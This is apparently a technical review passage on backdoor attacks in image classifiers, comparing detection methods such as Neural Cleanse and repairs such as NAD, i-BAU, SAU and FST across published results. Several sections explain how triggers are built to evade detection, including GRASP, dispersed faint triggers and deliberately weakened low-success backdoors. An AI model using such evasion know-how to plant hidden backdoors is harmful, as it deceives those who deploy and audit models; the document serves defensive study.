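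Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored models. In four, the trigger was a white square covering about 1% of the image. The other two were face recognisers with Trojan triggers covering 7%. All six scored above 3, while the matching clean models scored below 2. The test identified the true target each time, but it also flagged 23 people who weren't targets in the 1,283-person recogniser and one in a Trojan model. Wang and colleagues consider these false alarms harmless because such classes are easier to reach and the defender can include them in the repair.

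They also write that a class with an index above 2 has more than a 95% probability of being an outlier. This doesn't mean that the test would wrongly flag only 5% of clean models. If a clean model's mask sizes followed a normal distribution, about 2.3% of its classes would fall below the cut-off. A clean ten-class model would then have a 21% chance of at least one false alarm, and a clean 1,283-class model would have about 29 false alarms. The clean face recogniser had none, so its mask sizes can't have followed a normal distribution. The threshold's success on a handful of models is better evidence for it than the 95% figure.

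### Retraining on the reconstructed trigger

The reconstructed white squares were mostly close to the originals. The search reconstructed a 16-pixel square as a mask of size 12.0 in the digit classifier and 14.7 in the traffic-sign classifier, both in the same corner as the original. The reconstructed Trojan triggers were much smaller than the originals and in other parts of the image, with masks of 311 and 574 for originals of 3,481 and 3,598 pixels. All the reconstructions still had an ASR above 97.5%, so the search finds a trigger that works, but it may differ considerably from the one the attacker used.

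To see how far the reconstructed and original triggers activate the same backdoor, Wang and colleagues measured the 1% of neurons in the second-to-last layer most closely tied to it. In the traffic-sign model, these neurons' average activation was 43 on clean images, 270 with the reconstructed trigger and 304 with the original. In the model with the square Trojan trigger, the averages were 2.1, 8.1 and 17.1, so the reconstruction had less than half the original's effect on these neurons.

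This overlap matters for the repair, in which the defender adds the reconstructed trigger to some of her clean images, keeps their correct labels and fine-tunes the model on them. Unlike clean images, these activate the backdoor, so the gradient reaches the weights responsible for it. With the true trigger, the same procedure would be exact repair. *Gradient Shaping* (Zhu, Tang and colleagues, 2024) applied the procedure to CIFAR-10 models using 5,000 training images, 500 of them carrying the reconstructed trigger. Fine-tuning with a trigger reconstructed by TABOR, a related method, lowered the attack success rate of a BadNets patch by 97.5 percentage points.

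### Triggers that cover the whole picture

Measuring a trigger by the sum of its mask values works well for a small patch. In a 32×32 image, a 3×3 patch has a mask of size 9. A Blended overlay with a = 0.2 has a mask value of 0.2 at all 1,024 pixels, for a total of about 205. If reaching an ordinary class takes a mask of about 60, the patch's mask is unusually small but the overlay's is not. The search may still find a smaller pattern that activates the overlay's backdoor, as it did with the Trojan triggers, but such a pattern may not exist. A warp fits the formula even less well, because the colours it puts at each position depend on the picture.

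Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Dispersed Pixel Perturbation-based Imperceptible Backdoor Trigger for Image Classifier Models*, tested a trigger that is both spread out and faint. It raises or lowers each colour value by a small fixed amount, in a random pattern of blocks that covers everything but the margins. On CIFAR-10, they changed values by 4 on the 0 to 255 scale and used "dog" as the target class. The ASR was 95.3%, and clean accuracy was 87.1%, compared with 89.5% for a clean model. Neural Cleanse gave "dog" an anomaly index of 0.27. "Airplane" scored 8.90 and "car" 3.24, but both had masks larger than the median, so the test flagged no class.

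The sizes behind these scores show a problem that has little to do with the trigger. All ten are multiples of one small unit:

| Class | Ship | Truck | Frog | Horse | Dog | Deer | Cat | Bird | Car | Airplane |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask size | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 12 | 18 | 39 |

The median is 6 and the MAD is 2.5, so the denominator of the index is 3.7. Even a mask of size zero would score only about 1.6, so no class in this model could have been flagged, whatever trigger the attacker had used. Neural Cleanse can detect a small mask only if the MAD is less than about a third of the median, and here it was 42%. The mask for "dog" was also larger than four of the others, which suggests that the search found no shortcut to the target. But the scores come from a single model, and they don't show whether a white square would have been easier to detect under the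 same conditions.

With such a faint trigger, the main obstacle may be finding the mask rather than its size. Changing a mid-grey pixel by 4 steps takes a mask value of only about 0.03. Over the 24×24 pixels that the trigger covers, that adds up to 18, roughly the size of a 4×4 patch and small enough to look suspicious beside masks of 60. But to find this solution, the search would have had to set hundreds of faint values correctly, and a penalty on the sum of the mask tends to steer the search towards a few strong pixels instead.

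### How much distortion a trigger tolerates

Zhu, Tang and colleagues studied why the search succeeds with some triggers and fails with others. They explain this with the trigger effective radius, the smallest disturbance of the trigger's pixels that changes the model's answer, averaged over many triggered images. A trigger with a large radius still works when its pixels are somewhat wrong, but the smaller the radius, the more exact they must be.

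They measured the radius for ten attacks on CIFAR-10 and tested how well Neural Cleanse distinguished ten backdoored models from ten clean ones for each attack. They measured detection by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing would give 50%. Attacks with a larger radius were easier to detect, and the radius accounted for about 60% of the variation in AUC between attacks (squared correlation 0.60). This evidence is only suggestive, because there were just ten attacks and they also differ in other ways.

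The proposed mechanism depends on how a gradient search works. The search starts from a random mask and pattern and repeatedly adjusts them to lower the loss. If many approximate versions of the trigger work, the solution lies in a wide basin that the search will reach from many starting points. If only the exact trigger works, the basin is narrow, so the search has to start close by, and a large step can jump over it.

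Zhu, Tang and colleagues formalise this for a loss with a single input, treating the search as a process with two states, inside and outside the basin. Their printed formula for the chance of success can't be right, because it falls below zero as the number of steps grows. The corrected calculation is short. Let q be the chance that the search starts outside the basin and s the chance that one step takes it in. If it never leaves again, the chance that it has arrived after n steps is

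1 − q(1 − s)ⁿ

With invented values of q = 0.9 and s = 0.05 for a wide basin, the search succeeds within 20 steps 68% of the time. For a basin a tenth as wide, with q = 0.99 and s = 0.005, it succeeds 10% of the time. This supports the qualitative conclusion, although a real search over thousands of pixel values is much more complicated than this model.

To test the explanation, they built backdoors with a smaller radius. Their method, GRASP, trains the model to respond to the exact trigger but not to distorted copies of it. These are the AUCs for the BadNets patch on CIFAR-10 under four reconstruction methods:

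| Method | Ordinary BadNets | BadNets with GRASP |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 79.9% | 54.7% |
| TABOR | 84.0% | 56.1% |
| K-arm | 85.3% | 60.1% |
| Pixel | 91.8% | 80.2% |

Against the altered backdoor, Neural Cleanse drops almost to chance, but Pixel does as well as Neural Cleanse does against the ordinary one. The claim in *Gradient Shaping* that GRASP defeats all known methods of this type is therefore too strong. It is also unclear how many models each percentage is based on. The paper describes two clean and two backdoored models for each combination of dataset and network, which gives only four pairs to compare, too few to yield an AUC of 79.9% from a single run.

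When the search failed to find the GRASP trigger, it usually found a natural trigger, a pattern that exploits weaknesses produced by ordinary training. The reconstructed masks overlapped with the true ones by less than 20%, and the reconstructed patterns worked almost as well on clean models. A defender with a comparable clean model can check for a natural trigger by trying the pattern on that model. Retraining on a natural trigger does little against the backdoor. With TABOR's reconstruction, retraining lowered the ASR of the GRASP version of BadNets by 1.5 points, compared with 97.5 points for the ordinary version.

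Lowering the learning rate to a tenth of the usual minimum didn't help Neural Cleanse, whose AUC was still around 55%. Smaller steps should have improved detection if the main problem were that the search jumps over the basin. But Zhu, Tang and colleagues had also predicted that small steps would leave the search stuck in other basins, so the result fits their account without showing which obstacle matters more.

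A trigger with a small radius isn't necessarily fragile in use. Under the strongest brightness change tested, the ASR was 69.2% with GRASP and 74.6% without it, and under a medium contrast change it was 33.2% with GRASP and 16.8% without it. The radius measures the most damaging small disturbance an optimiser can find, and a change in lighting is rarely that disturbance. However, the attacker can't make the radius too small, because if the trigger tolerates less noise than the model's ordinary classification does, the defender can add enough noise to every incoming image to disable the trigger without changing the other answers.

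### Backdoors that rarely fire

GRASP keeps the ASR high and makes the trigger harder to find. *Low-ASR Backdoors* (Riaz and Yu, 2026) instead studies models in which the trigger seldom works. Riaz and Yu imagine a supplier who plants a strong backdoor, then weakens it with further training before handing over the model. This training has the same form as exact repair but stops before the effect is quite gone. They define a low ASR as one above zero and below a preset limit, for which they give no number, and a clean model would usually meet that definition too.

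They tested four detectors, each of which relies on a different signal:

- Neural Cleanse looks for a class with an unusually small reconstructed trigger.
- STRIP checks incoming images. It blends other pictures into the image and measures the entropy of the answers, which is zero if the model is always certain of the same class and rises as its answers vary. A strong trigger keeps forcing the target class, so low entropy is suspicious.
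- FreeEagle works on the model's internal representations. It computes an artificial representation for each class and tabulates how strongly each activates the other classes. The target of a backdoor shows up as a class that many of the others activate.
- DeBackdoor searches over many kinds of trigger for the one with the highest continuous ASR, a smooth version of the ASR that is easier to optimise. A score near 1 means it found a trigger that works almost every time.

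All four detected the strong backdoors and missed the weak ones. On CIFAR-10, FreeEagle scored the strong model at 2.511 and the weak one at 0.219, with a threshold of 1. DeBackdoor's scores on three datasets show the same pattern:

| Dataset | Clean model | Strong backdoor | Weak backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 0.32 | 1.00 | 0.48 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.11 | 0.91 | 0.16 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.15 |

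This is expected from how the detectors work. DeBackdoor looks for a trigger with a high success rate, and in the weak models even the attacker's own trigger no longer has a high success rate. The weak models still score about one and a half times as high as the clean ones on every dataset. Whether a defender could use that difference depends on how much the scores of clean models vary, which a single clean score per dataset can't show.

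In four weak CIFAR-10 models with patch triggers, the target class scored between 0.11 and 0.21, while the highest-scoring class reached between 0.38 and 0.60. The 0.16 in the table therefore looks like the true target's score, but a defender wouldn't know the target and would look at the highest score. In a weak WaNet model for traffic signs, five classes scored above 0.9, yet Riaz and Yu list the model as one that DeBackdoor classified as clean. A defender who rejected every model with a score that high would have rejected this one, possibly because of the wrong class. In a weak traffic-sign model with a Blended trigger, the target still ranked first of 43 classes, with a score of 0.50 against 0.43 for the next.

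If a trigger doesn't fire on an image, the attack has failed and the defender loses nothing by letting the image through. STRIP's failure therefore matters only for the few images on which the trigger does fire, but Riaz and Yu report entropies for triggered images in general. Their measurements do show that weak triggers stop working sooner as the blending gets stronger, so STRIP would probably miss many of the successful attacks too. STRIP can also fail for reasons unrelated to the trigger. When Wang, Zhao and colleagues tried it on their dispersed-pixel backdoor on CIFAR-10, more than half of the images had an entropy near zero, with or without the trigger. The blending had barely changed the model's predictions on clean images, so STRIP had little difference to detect.

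### Whether a rarely firing backdoor is still useful

Riaz and Yu argue that a backdoor with a low ASR can still be harmful, because the attacker needs only one image that works. He can keep a copy of the model, try the trigger on many pictures and submit one that succeeds. If the ASR is 2%, this takes 50 attempts on average. But the same argument applies to any model that makes mistakes. If a clean model assigns 0.67% of other images to the target class, the attacker finds one of those after about 150 attempts without a backdoor, so in this example the weak backdoor cuts his search to about a third. It also helps him only if he can choose the picture. Someone who puts a sticker on a stop sign can't choose the angle or the light in which a passing car photographs it, so a trigger that works one time in fifty is much less useful to him than one that works nearly every time.

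Some evidence suggests that the weakened models have a residual backdoor. Riaz and Yu gave triggered images to clean, strong and weak models and found that the weak ones still slightly favored the target class. Maps of the pixels that influenced the answer also showed some activity around the trigger. DeBackdoor's results partly conflict with this. In two of the four weak CIFAR-10 models with patches, the target had the lowest score of all ten classes, as if the further training had shifted the model's predictions away from it.

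Riaz and Yu's main evidence for usefulness comes from adversarial perturbations, which are small changes computed for one particular image to push it into a chosen class. The attacker follows the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, step by step, until the model's answer changes, and this works on clean models too. They counted the steps needed to reach the target class. Clean images on a clean model took about 30 steps on average, while triggered images on a weak model took about 2, excluding images on which the trigger had already worked.

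This comparison changes the model and the image at the same time:

| | Clean model | Weak backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | About 30 steps | Not reported |
| Triggered images | Not reported | About 2 steps |

Without the two missing results, the difference has several possible explanations. The patch may cover part of the object and make the image easier to push into another class on any model. The further training may have made the weak model easier to push in general, in which case clean images would also need few steps. The drop to 2 would clearly come from the combination of trigger and backdoored model only if both missing numbers were close to 30. The experiment would also need a second target class to show that the effect is specific to the class the attacker chose. Riaz and Yu don't report the step size or the number of images, so the ordinary variation between images is also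 unknown.

Even a properly controlled difference in the number of steps would not by itself make the backdoor useful, because the attacker does this computation on his own copy, where 28 extra steps take little computing time. Fewer steps would help him if they left a smaller change in the image, or a change that survives attempts to clean the image. Riaz and Yu tested whether the change survives by reducing the number of colour levels and then blurring the image. This removed the effect of 80% of ordinary adversarial perturbations but only 0.05% of the weak backdoor's successes. However, blurring affects faint noise far more than a solid patch, whether or not the model has a backdoor, so the fair comparison would be with an adversarial patch of the same size on a clean model.

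## Seven triggers against six repairs: reading the success rates left behind

Inventors of a repair usually test it on models, triggers and settings of their own choosing, which makes their figures hard to compare. Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, gave six repairs the same seven backdoored models. They trained a PreAct-ResNet18, a mid-sized image network, on CIFAR-10 seven times, each time with a different trigger on 10% of the training images and "airplane" as the target class. Each repair could use 5% clean images, or 2,500 pictures. These are the ASRs before and after repair:

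| Trigger | No repair | Neural Cleanse | NAD | i-BAU | FT-SAM | FST | SAU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 93.79% | 2.01% | 1.96% | 4.48% | 1.63% | 1.46% | 1.30% |
| Trojan | 99.99% | 2.76% | 5.77% | 0.54% | 4.12% | 8.93% | 1.39% |
| Input-Aware | 99.30% | 0.70% | 0.92% | 0.02% | 1.07% | 0.00% | 1.26% |
| WaNet | 98.90% | 98.90% | 0.73% | 0.88% | 0.96% | 0.26% | 0.82% |
| SSBA | 97.07% | 97.07% | 70.77% | 2.89% | 4.06% | 0.54% | 2.16% |
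| LF | 99.06% | 99.06% | 75.47% | 11.99% | 6.43% | 5.43% | 2.49% |
| Blended | 99.76% | 99.76% | 47.64% | 26.83% | 12.17% | 0.20% | 5.20% |
| Mean | 98.26% | 57.18% | 29.04% | 6.80% | 4.35% | 2.40% | 2.09% |

SAU has the lowest mean, but its lead over FST depends on the Trojan row. Without it, the means are 2.2% for SAU and 1.3% for FST. Ranking the repairs by median also changes the order, with FST first at 0.54% and i-BAU (2.89%) ahead of FT-SAM (4.06%). NAD has a median of 5.77% but a mean of 29.04%, because it nearly removes four backdoors and leaves the other three between 47% and 76%. The figures have no error bars, so small differences between columns mean little. Zhu and Wu also helped develop FT-SAM, and Wu helped develop SAU, so the people running these two repairs knew them well.

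### Four models that came back unrepaired

Neural Cleanse, which reconstructs a trigger and uses it for the repair, reduces the ASR of three backdoors to below 3% and leaves the ASR of the other four exactly unchanged. CIFAR-10 has 9,000 test images outside the target class, so one changed answer would shift the ASR by 0.01 percentage points. Any real change to the weights would almost certainly have altered at least one answer in each of the four models.

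Zhu, Liang and Wu used the code and settings of BackdoorBench, whose documentation supports this reading. In it, Wu and colleagues describe Neural Cleanse as a search that decides whether the model has a backdoor, followed by the repair. The ASR drops sharply if the search detects the backdoor and stays high otherwise. Their description implies, but does not state, that the program returns the model unchanged when it flags nothing.

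The mean of 57.18% combines three repaired models, which average 1.8%, with four untouched ones, which average 98.7%, so it describes none of the seven. If the search had flagged one more backdoor, the mean would have dropped by about 14 points, and that could easily happen by chance. When Wu and colleagues repeated their tests with five random seeds, they found the detection step very unstable, with large differences in ASR between runs of the same test.

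Neural Cleanse's hits and misses fit its method, which searches for a small mask. Of the three triggers it detected, BadNets and Trojan use patches. Input-Aware makes a new pattern for each image, but BackdoorBench sets its mask density to 0.032, which would be about 33 of the 1,024 pixels. The four triggers it missed all change the whole picture. *Pick your Poison* (Lukas and Kerschbaum, 2023) found a similar split between detection and repair. On smaller models, Neural Cleanse often missed the attack but reconstructed the trigger well when it detected one. On larger models, it detected attacks but often failed to reconstruct the trigger accurately enough for a repair.

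### Copying a teacher that may still have the backdoor

NAD, short for neural attention distillation, begins with ordinary fine-tuning on clean images. The defender keeps the fine-tuned model as a teacher, then returns to the backdoored model and fine-tunes it again as a student, with this objective:

minimise [ error on clean images + β × difference between the attention maps of student and teacher ]

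An attention map records how strongly a layer responds at each position in the image. BackdoorBench trains the teacher for ten epochs and weights the comparison between teacher and student by 500, 1,000 and 1,000 for three parts of the network.

The teacher is the weakness because it is a fine-tuned copy of the backdoored model. If fine-tuning leaves the backdoor in place, the student learns from a model that still has it. Both models are also given only clean images, so the maps never show how either responds to a trigger.

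The 2023 tests of FT-SAM make it possible to check this. For five of the seven backdoors, the ASR before repair is the same to two decimal places in both papers, so they almost certainly tested the same models. NAD worked against BadNets and WaNet, as plain fine-tuning had, but it helped only a little where fine-tuning had failed, lowering the ASR of SSBA from 90.04% to 70.77% and of LF from 93.89% to 75.47%. Trojan is the exception, at 5.77% with NAD and 35.50% with fine-tuning, but its fine-tuning results were erratic.

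WaNet shifts pixels across the whole image, yet both NAD and plain fine-tuning removed it. How much of the image a trigger covers therefore does not alone explain NAD's failures.

### Training against the worst change to the image

The other repairs don't rely on clean images alone to reach the backdoor. i-BAU (implicit backdoor adversarial unlearning) looks for a single change δ that causes as many errors as possible when added to every clean image, and trains the model to classify the changed images correctly:

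min over weights, max over δ of the error on images x + δ, with a limit on the size of δ

i-BAU's method resembles a trigger search, but it has no target class and doesn't favor small patches. The change it finds can spread over the whole image, so i-BAU can remove backdoors that Neural Cleanse misses. It lowers the attack success rate to 2.89% for SSBA and 0.88% for WaNet, but the WaNet result is weak evidence for i-BAU because plain fine-tuning does almost as well.

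Blended remains at 26.83%. One possible reason is that the overlay shifts each pixel by a(p − x), which depends on the picture. With a = 0.2 and a trigger value of 250, a pixel of 100 rises by 30 and a pixel of 200 by 10, so no single δ reproduces the trigger exactly. But SSBA's noise also varies from image to image, and i-BAU nearly removed that backdoor. The limit on δ may matter more, because SSBA's noise is much fainter than the overlay.

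SAU, or shared adversarial unlearning, lets the change differ from image to image. It keeps the original backdoored model for comparison and looks for changes that make both that model and the one under repair give the same wrong answer. It then trains the second model to stop agreeing:

minimise [ error on clean images + penalty for repeating the original model's wrong answers on changed images ]

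The comparison is based on the idea that the repaired model inherits the backdoor from the original, so errors that both models make are the most useful for finding it. SAU doesn't need one pattern that works on every image, so an overlay that affects each image differently is no special obstacle. SAU's highest ASR in the table is 5.20%, for Blended, and no other repair has a lower maximum.

### Replacing the last layer

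FST, which stands for feature shift tuning, makes no attempt to find a trigger or to imitate one. The last layer of a classifier turns the features computed by the earlier layers into a score for each class. FST resets this layer to random weights and fine-tunes the whole network with a penalty for returning to the old ones:

minimise [ error on clean images + α × (w · w₀) ], with the length of w fixed

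Here w stands for the new last-layer weights and w₀ for the model's original ones. Their product is large when they point in the same direction. Since the new layer can't weight the features as the old one did, the earlier layers have to change the features too, including those that linked the trigger to the target class.

A repair of this kind should work equally well whatever the trigger's shape, and the results in the table partly support this. FST leaves attack success rates of 0.20% for Blended, 0.26% for WaNet and 0.54% for SSBA, the lowest in the table for these three triggers. It does worst on Trojan, a patch trigger, at 8.93%.

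Some of FST's rates are probably below the clean baseline. The Blended model's clean accuracy is 92.61%, so its ordinary errors, if spread evenly across classes, would alone give an ASR of about 0.8%. The measured 0.20% is therefore not evidence of a more thorough repair.

### The same repairs on other models

Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, tested eight existing repairs and a new one. They also poisoned 10% of the training images and gave the defender 5% clean data, but used a ResNet-18 and three datasets. For fine-pruning, the oldest repair in the comparison, the remaining ASR depends heavily on the dataset:

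| Trigger | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB (traffic signs) | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100.00% | 100.00% | 99.94% |
| Trojan | 2.11% | 99.99% | 99.12% |
| Blended | 13.96% | 97.84% | 0.43% |
| Input-Aware | 0.32% | 75.58% | 0.09% |
| WaNet | 0.79% | 10.79% | 0.17% |
| LIRA (a learned, faint trigger) | 0.24% | 7.99% | 0.32% |

On Tiny ImageNet, fine-pruning almost eliminates a trigger that overlays the whole picture but leaves a patch trigger fully working, so a spread-out trigger isn't always harder to remove. Both triggers survive fine-pruning on the traffic-sign dataset.

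Two details of the set-up help explain the BadNets row. Iwahana and colleagues used a picture of a sunflower as the trigger instead of BackdoorBench's white 3×3 square, so "BadNets" refers to different backdoors in the two comparisons. They also set the pruning ratio to 0.2. In the original fine-pruning experiments, the ASR collapsed only after more than two-thirds of a layer's neurons were removed, so pruning a fifth may add little to ordinary fine-tuning.

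Fine-tuning may even have restored the backdoor. In a separate experiment, Iwahana and colleagues pruned the neurons that their own method had linked to the backdoor. On the traffic signs, this reduced the ASR of BadNets from 100% to 0.30%, with a clean accuracy of 94.51%. Fine-tuning the pruned model on clean images raised accuracy to 95.08% and the ASR to 98.81%. In the earlier cases where fine-tuning raised the ASR after pruning, the increases were far smaller.

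The newer repairs also produce different results in different studies. On CIFAR-10, FST left an average ASR of 39.93% over the six attacks tested by Iwahana and colleagues, compared with 2.40% over the seven tested by Zhu, Liang and Wu. The sunflower trigger accounts for part of the difference, since FST left its ASR at 100%. But the two teams also got different results for Blended, even though both used the same kind of trigger, a Hello Kitty picture at a = 0.2.

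Amula, Samavedam and colleagues, in *Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense via Activation Space Manipulation*, provide a third set of results, with only 1% of the CIFAR-10 images poisoned. These are the ASRs for Blended on CIFAR-10 in the three comparisons, with clean accuracy in brackets:

| Repair | Zhu, Liang and Wu | Iwahana and colleagues | Amula and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.76% | 99.91% (93.29%) | 92.94% (93.06%) |
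| FT-SAM | 12.17% (92.88%) | 4.50% (92.71%) | 49.67% (93.03%) |
| SAU | 5.20% (91.75%) | 0.84% (90.65%) | Not tested |
| FST | 0.20% (92.61%) | 36.19% (93.11%) | Not tested |
| i-BAU | 26.83% (89.43%) | Not tested | 2.31% (81.54%) |
| NAD | 47.64% | Not tested | 3.84% (80.79%) |

The accuracies in the first column come from a separate test whose other figures match the Blended models.

FST is the best repair in the first column and the worst in the second, where FT-SAM does much better. In the third column, FT-SAM does worse than i-BAU and NAD. However, for every repair with two or more accuracies, a lower ASR goes with a lower accuracy, though FT-SAM's accuracies differ by only 0.3 points, which could be chance. i-BAU and NAD look much stronger in the third column, but there they also reduce accuracy by about 12 points. The teams may partly have measured the same trade-off at different points,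 depending on how far their settings moved the weights.

A defender without the trigger can't use the ASR to choose the settings. In BackdoorBench, Wu and colleagues used the settings that each method's inventors recommended, or ones that reproduced published results, and kept them fixed in the other tests. They didn't search for the best settings for each test, partly because nobody could offer a rule for finding them in practice. They argue that sensitivity to settings should count as part of a method's performance.

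Iwahana and colleagues instead chose settings for several methods, including their own, separately for each dataset. They also changed TSBD, the two-stage repair that resets suspicious weights before fine-tuning. Its special fine-tuning step lowered accuracy so much in their tests that they replaced it with ordinary fine-tuning. Their average attack success rate of 47.38% for TSBD on CIFAR-10 is therefore for a modified version, while the 2.18% its inventors reported is for the original version and a different set of attacks.

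SAU gives the most consistent results in these two comparisons. In the tests by Iwahana and colleagues, it left an average ASR of 1.14% on CIFAR-10, 0.09% on the traffic signs and 2.59% on CIFAR-10 with a larger network, ResNet-50. FT-SAM left 2.02%, 34.09% and 6.46% respectively. These results support Zhu, Liang and Wu's figures, since none of SAU's inventors took part in the later tests.

### Repairs that work on features instead of pixels

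Both 2025 papers propose a repair that doesn't require knowing what the trigger looks like. Any trigger, whether a patch or a warp, has to change the features in the last layers enough to produce the target class. A defender who can estimate that change can train the model against it directly.

Iwahana and colleagues do this with the features that enter the last layer. For each class k, they compute the smallest shift s that, added to the features x̂ of every clean image, makes the model choose k:

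minimise ‖s‖, subject to (wₖ − wⱼ) · (x̂ᵢ + s) ≥ 0 for every image i and every other class j

Here wₖ and wⱼ are the last-layer weights for the two classes. The product on the left compares their scores, apart from a constant, and the condition requires class k to have the higher score on every image. This problem is convex, unlike the trigger search of Neural Cleanse, so any local minimum is also a global minimum.

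A class with an unusually short shift is the suspected target. On CIFAR-10, the target's shift was 2.35 to 2.92 standard deviations below the average over all classes, while the lowest score in a clean model was −1.48. The cut-off was −2.0 for CIFAR-10 and the traffic signs. It was −3.5 for Tiny ImageNet, because the clean model's lowest score there was −2.45 and a cut-off of −2.0 would have flagged it. The lowest of 200 scores is naturally more extreme than the lowest of ten, but having to adjust the cut-off means that a defender needs clean models of a similar kind to set it.

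The defender then fine-tunes the model to give each image its correct label both with and without the suspected shift:

minimise [ L(x̂, y) + β L(x̂ + s, y) ]

This left an average ASR of 2.43% on CIFAR-10, 2.39% on the traffic signs and 0.41% on Tiny ImageNet. By Iwahana and colleagues' own combined score, their repair did worse than FT-SAM on CIFAR-10 and worse than SAU on the traffic signs, despite their claim of consistently superior results. It came first on Tiny ImageNet and on ResNet-50.

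Prototype-guided repair (PGBD), the method of Amula and colleagues, works on the last convolutional layer. It takes the average activation of each class as its prototype P and draws a vector from each class to the target:

V = P(target) − P(correct class)

For a clean image with activations f, the prototype loss is the squared distance to the prototype of the correct class, ‖f − P‖². Its gradient with respect to the activations is 2(f − P), which points from the prototype to the image. The repair adds a penalty for the cosine between this gradient and V:

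minimise [ classification loss + λ × cos(∇‖f − P‖², V) ]

In a simplified layer with two activations, suppose the frog prototype is at (0, 0) and the target's is at (4, 0). A frog picture at (1, 1) has a cosine of 0.71 with the direction from the frog prototype to the target's. At (−1, 1) its cosine would be −0.71, so training pushes frogs to the side away from the target. This can stop a backdoor only if the trigger moves images roughly in the direction from frog to target. Amula and colleagues measured the direction in which real triggers move images and found that it agreed well with V in the late layers.

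On CIFAR-10, PGBD reduced the ASR to between 0.31% and 6.76% for six attacks. The basic version needs the target class, which Amula and colleagues obtain from Neural Cleanse. They consider its prediction reliable, but the results of Zhu, Liang and Wu suggest it is unreliable for spread-out triggers. A second version avoids the problem by treating each class as the target in turn. On average across CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the traffic signs, it reduced the ASR of Blended from 96.24% to 0.39%, but also reduced clean accuracy from 86.89% to 78.41%.

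Amula and colleagues also tested sunglasses, tattoos and masks as triggers on photographs of celebrities, and they describe their repair, PGBD, as the first to work against such objects. Fine-pruning had already removed a sunglasses backdoor from a face recogniser in 2018, although the new photographs show many different pairs of sunglasses. PGBD lowered the ASR for sunglasses from 86.19% to 4.97%, but accuracy fell from 93.33% to 71.67%.

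### How many poisoned and how many clean images

Amula and colleagues attribute many failures of older repairs to the low poisoning rate. On Tiny ImageNet, FT-SAM left Blended with a 92.68% attack success rate at 1% poisoning, whereas Iwahana and colleagues measured 0.17% at 10% poisoning. If the poisoning rate explains this gap, backdoors are harder to remove when fewer images are poisoned. Lukas and Kerschbaum argue instead that poisoning more images makes a backdoor harder to remove but easier to detect.

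Neither rule holds for all the results. On the traffic signs, FT-SAM left Blended with a success rate of 19.70% at 1% poisoning and 60.78% at 10%. Amula and colleagues poisoned 10% of CIFAR-100, and FT-SAM still left a success rate of 84.48%. They also report a learning rate of 0.0001 for all their experiments, a hundredth of what Iwahana and colleagues used for fine-pruning. If the rival repairs also ran at that rate, some may have failed because they hardly changed the weights.

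BackdoorBench is better evidence because it varies only the poisoning rate. In most cases the ASR after repair rises with the poisoning rate, as Lukas and Kerschbaum would expect, but in some it rises and then falls sharply. For NAD against BadNets, it keeps rising in DenseNet-161 but eventually falls in VGG-19 and MobileNetV3-Large. A comparison at a single poisoning rate can therefore favour a repair that would do badly at another.

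The usual 5% of clean data also amounts to 250 pictures per class on CIFAR-10 but only 25 on Tiny ImageNet. Lukas and Kerschbaum report that their repair worked against every data-poisoning attack they tested with only 1% of clean data on CIFAR-10 and 2.5% on ImageNet, and lowered accuracy by at most 2%. It pushes the model's internal features as far as possible from those of a frozen copy while keeping its answers on trusted images correct. FST is similar but pushes only the last-layer weights away from their original values. On the full ImageNet collection, 2.5% is still about 32,000 labelled pictures, which a defender has to collect and check.

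### The price in clean accuracy

Iwahana and colleagues found that SAU lowered average clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 93.73% to 89.96%, while FT-SAM lowered it to 92.86%. The drops were larger on Tiny ImageNet. For the BadNets model there, accuracy fell from 61.98% to 52.96% with FT-SAM, 52.95% with SAU, and 56.33% with Iwahana and colleagues' own repair. With only 25 clean images per class, a repair that changes the features substantially has little data for relearning them.

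Some researchers combine accuracy and ASR in one score, which can conceal this cost. Amula and colleagues use

Γ = ½ [ accuracy after / accuracy before + (1 − ASR after / ASR before) ]

and cap the first term at 1. A perfect repair scores 1, but a program that returns the model untouched scores 0.5, as does one that destroys the model completely while reducing the ASR to zero. On CIFAR-100 with Blended, a rival repair called MCL lowered accuracy from 69.01% to 28.03% and the ASR to zero, for a score of 0.70. FT-SAM kept accuracy at 64.92% but left the ASR at 84.48%, and scored 0.55. Neither model would be much use to a defender. The score of Iwahana and colleagues has the same midpoint, so fine-pruning gets 49.94 out of 100 on CIFAR-10 for leaving BadNets at 100%.

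The main results of all three comparisons also omit recovered accuracy, so they don't show how many triggered frog images the repaired models correctly classify as frogs again.

In the CIFAR-10 tests of Iwahana and colleagues, SAU added about 3.8 errors per 100 ordinary images and prevented about 98.6 successful attacks per 100 triggered ones. By a rough calculation, even if SAU restored the true label every time it stopped an attack, it would reduce total errors only if more than about one incoming image in 27 carried the trigger. Few systems would receive that many, so the case for repair depends on errors caused by the attack being much more harmful than ordinary ones. That is plausible for a face recogniser that opens a door, but less so for a program that sorts holiday photographs.

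## Testing whether a repaired model still responds to an altered trigger

An ASR of 2% after repair means that the attacker's original trigger rarely works. The repair may have removed the model's response to the trigger, or it may have changed the model just enough to block the original trigger, so that a slightly different one could still work. Zhu, Liang and Wu compared six repairs on seven backdoors to find out which had happened, and concluded that the backdoors "just lie dormant rather than being eliminated". They based this on measurements of neurons inside the repaired models and a search for altered triggers that work again.

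### Comparing neurons before and after repair

The backdoor existence coefficient estimates how much a repaired model still processes triggered images as the backdoored model did. Calculating it requires the trigger, the backdoored model and a clean model of the same design, so researchers can use it, but a defender who has only the finished model cannot.

In each layer of the backdoored model, Zhu, Liang and Wu pick the neurons whose activation changes most when they add the trigger to an image. They then run the same triggered images through the backdoored, repaired and clean models and record the activations of the neurons in those positions. They compare the models in pairs using centred kernel alignment (CKA). For each model, CKA calculates how similar the recorded activations are for every pair of images, after subtracting the average over all images. It then measures how well these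 similarities agree between the two models. The result is 1 if they follow the same pattern and 0 if they are unrelated.

The last step puts these similarities on a scale where the clean model scores 0 and the backdoored model scores 1:

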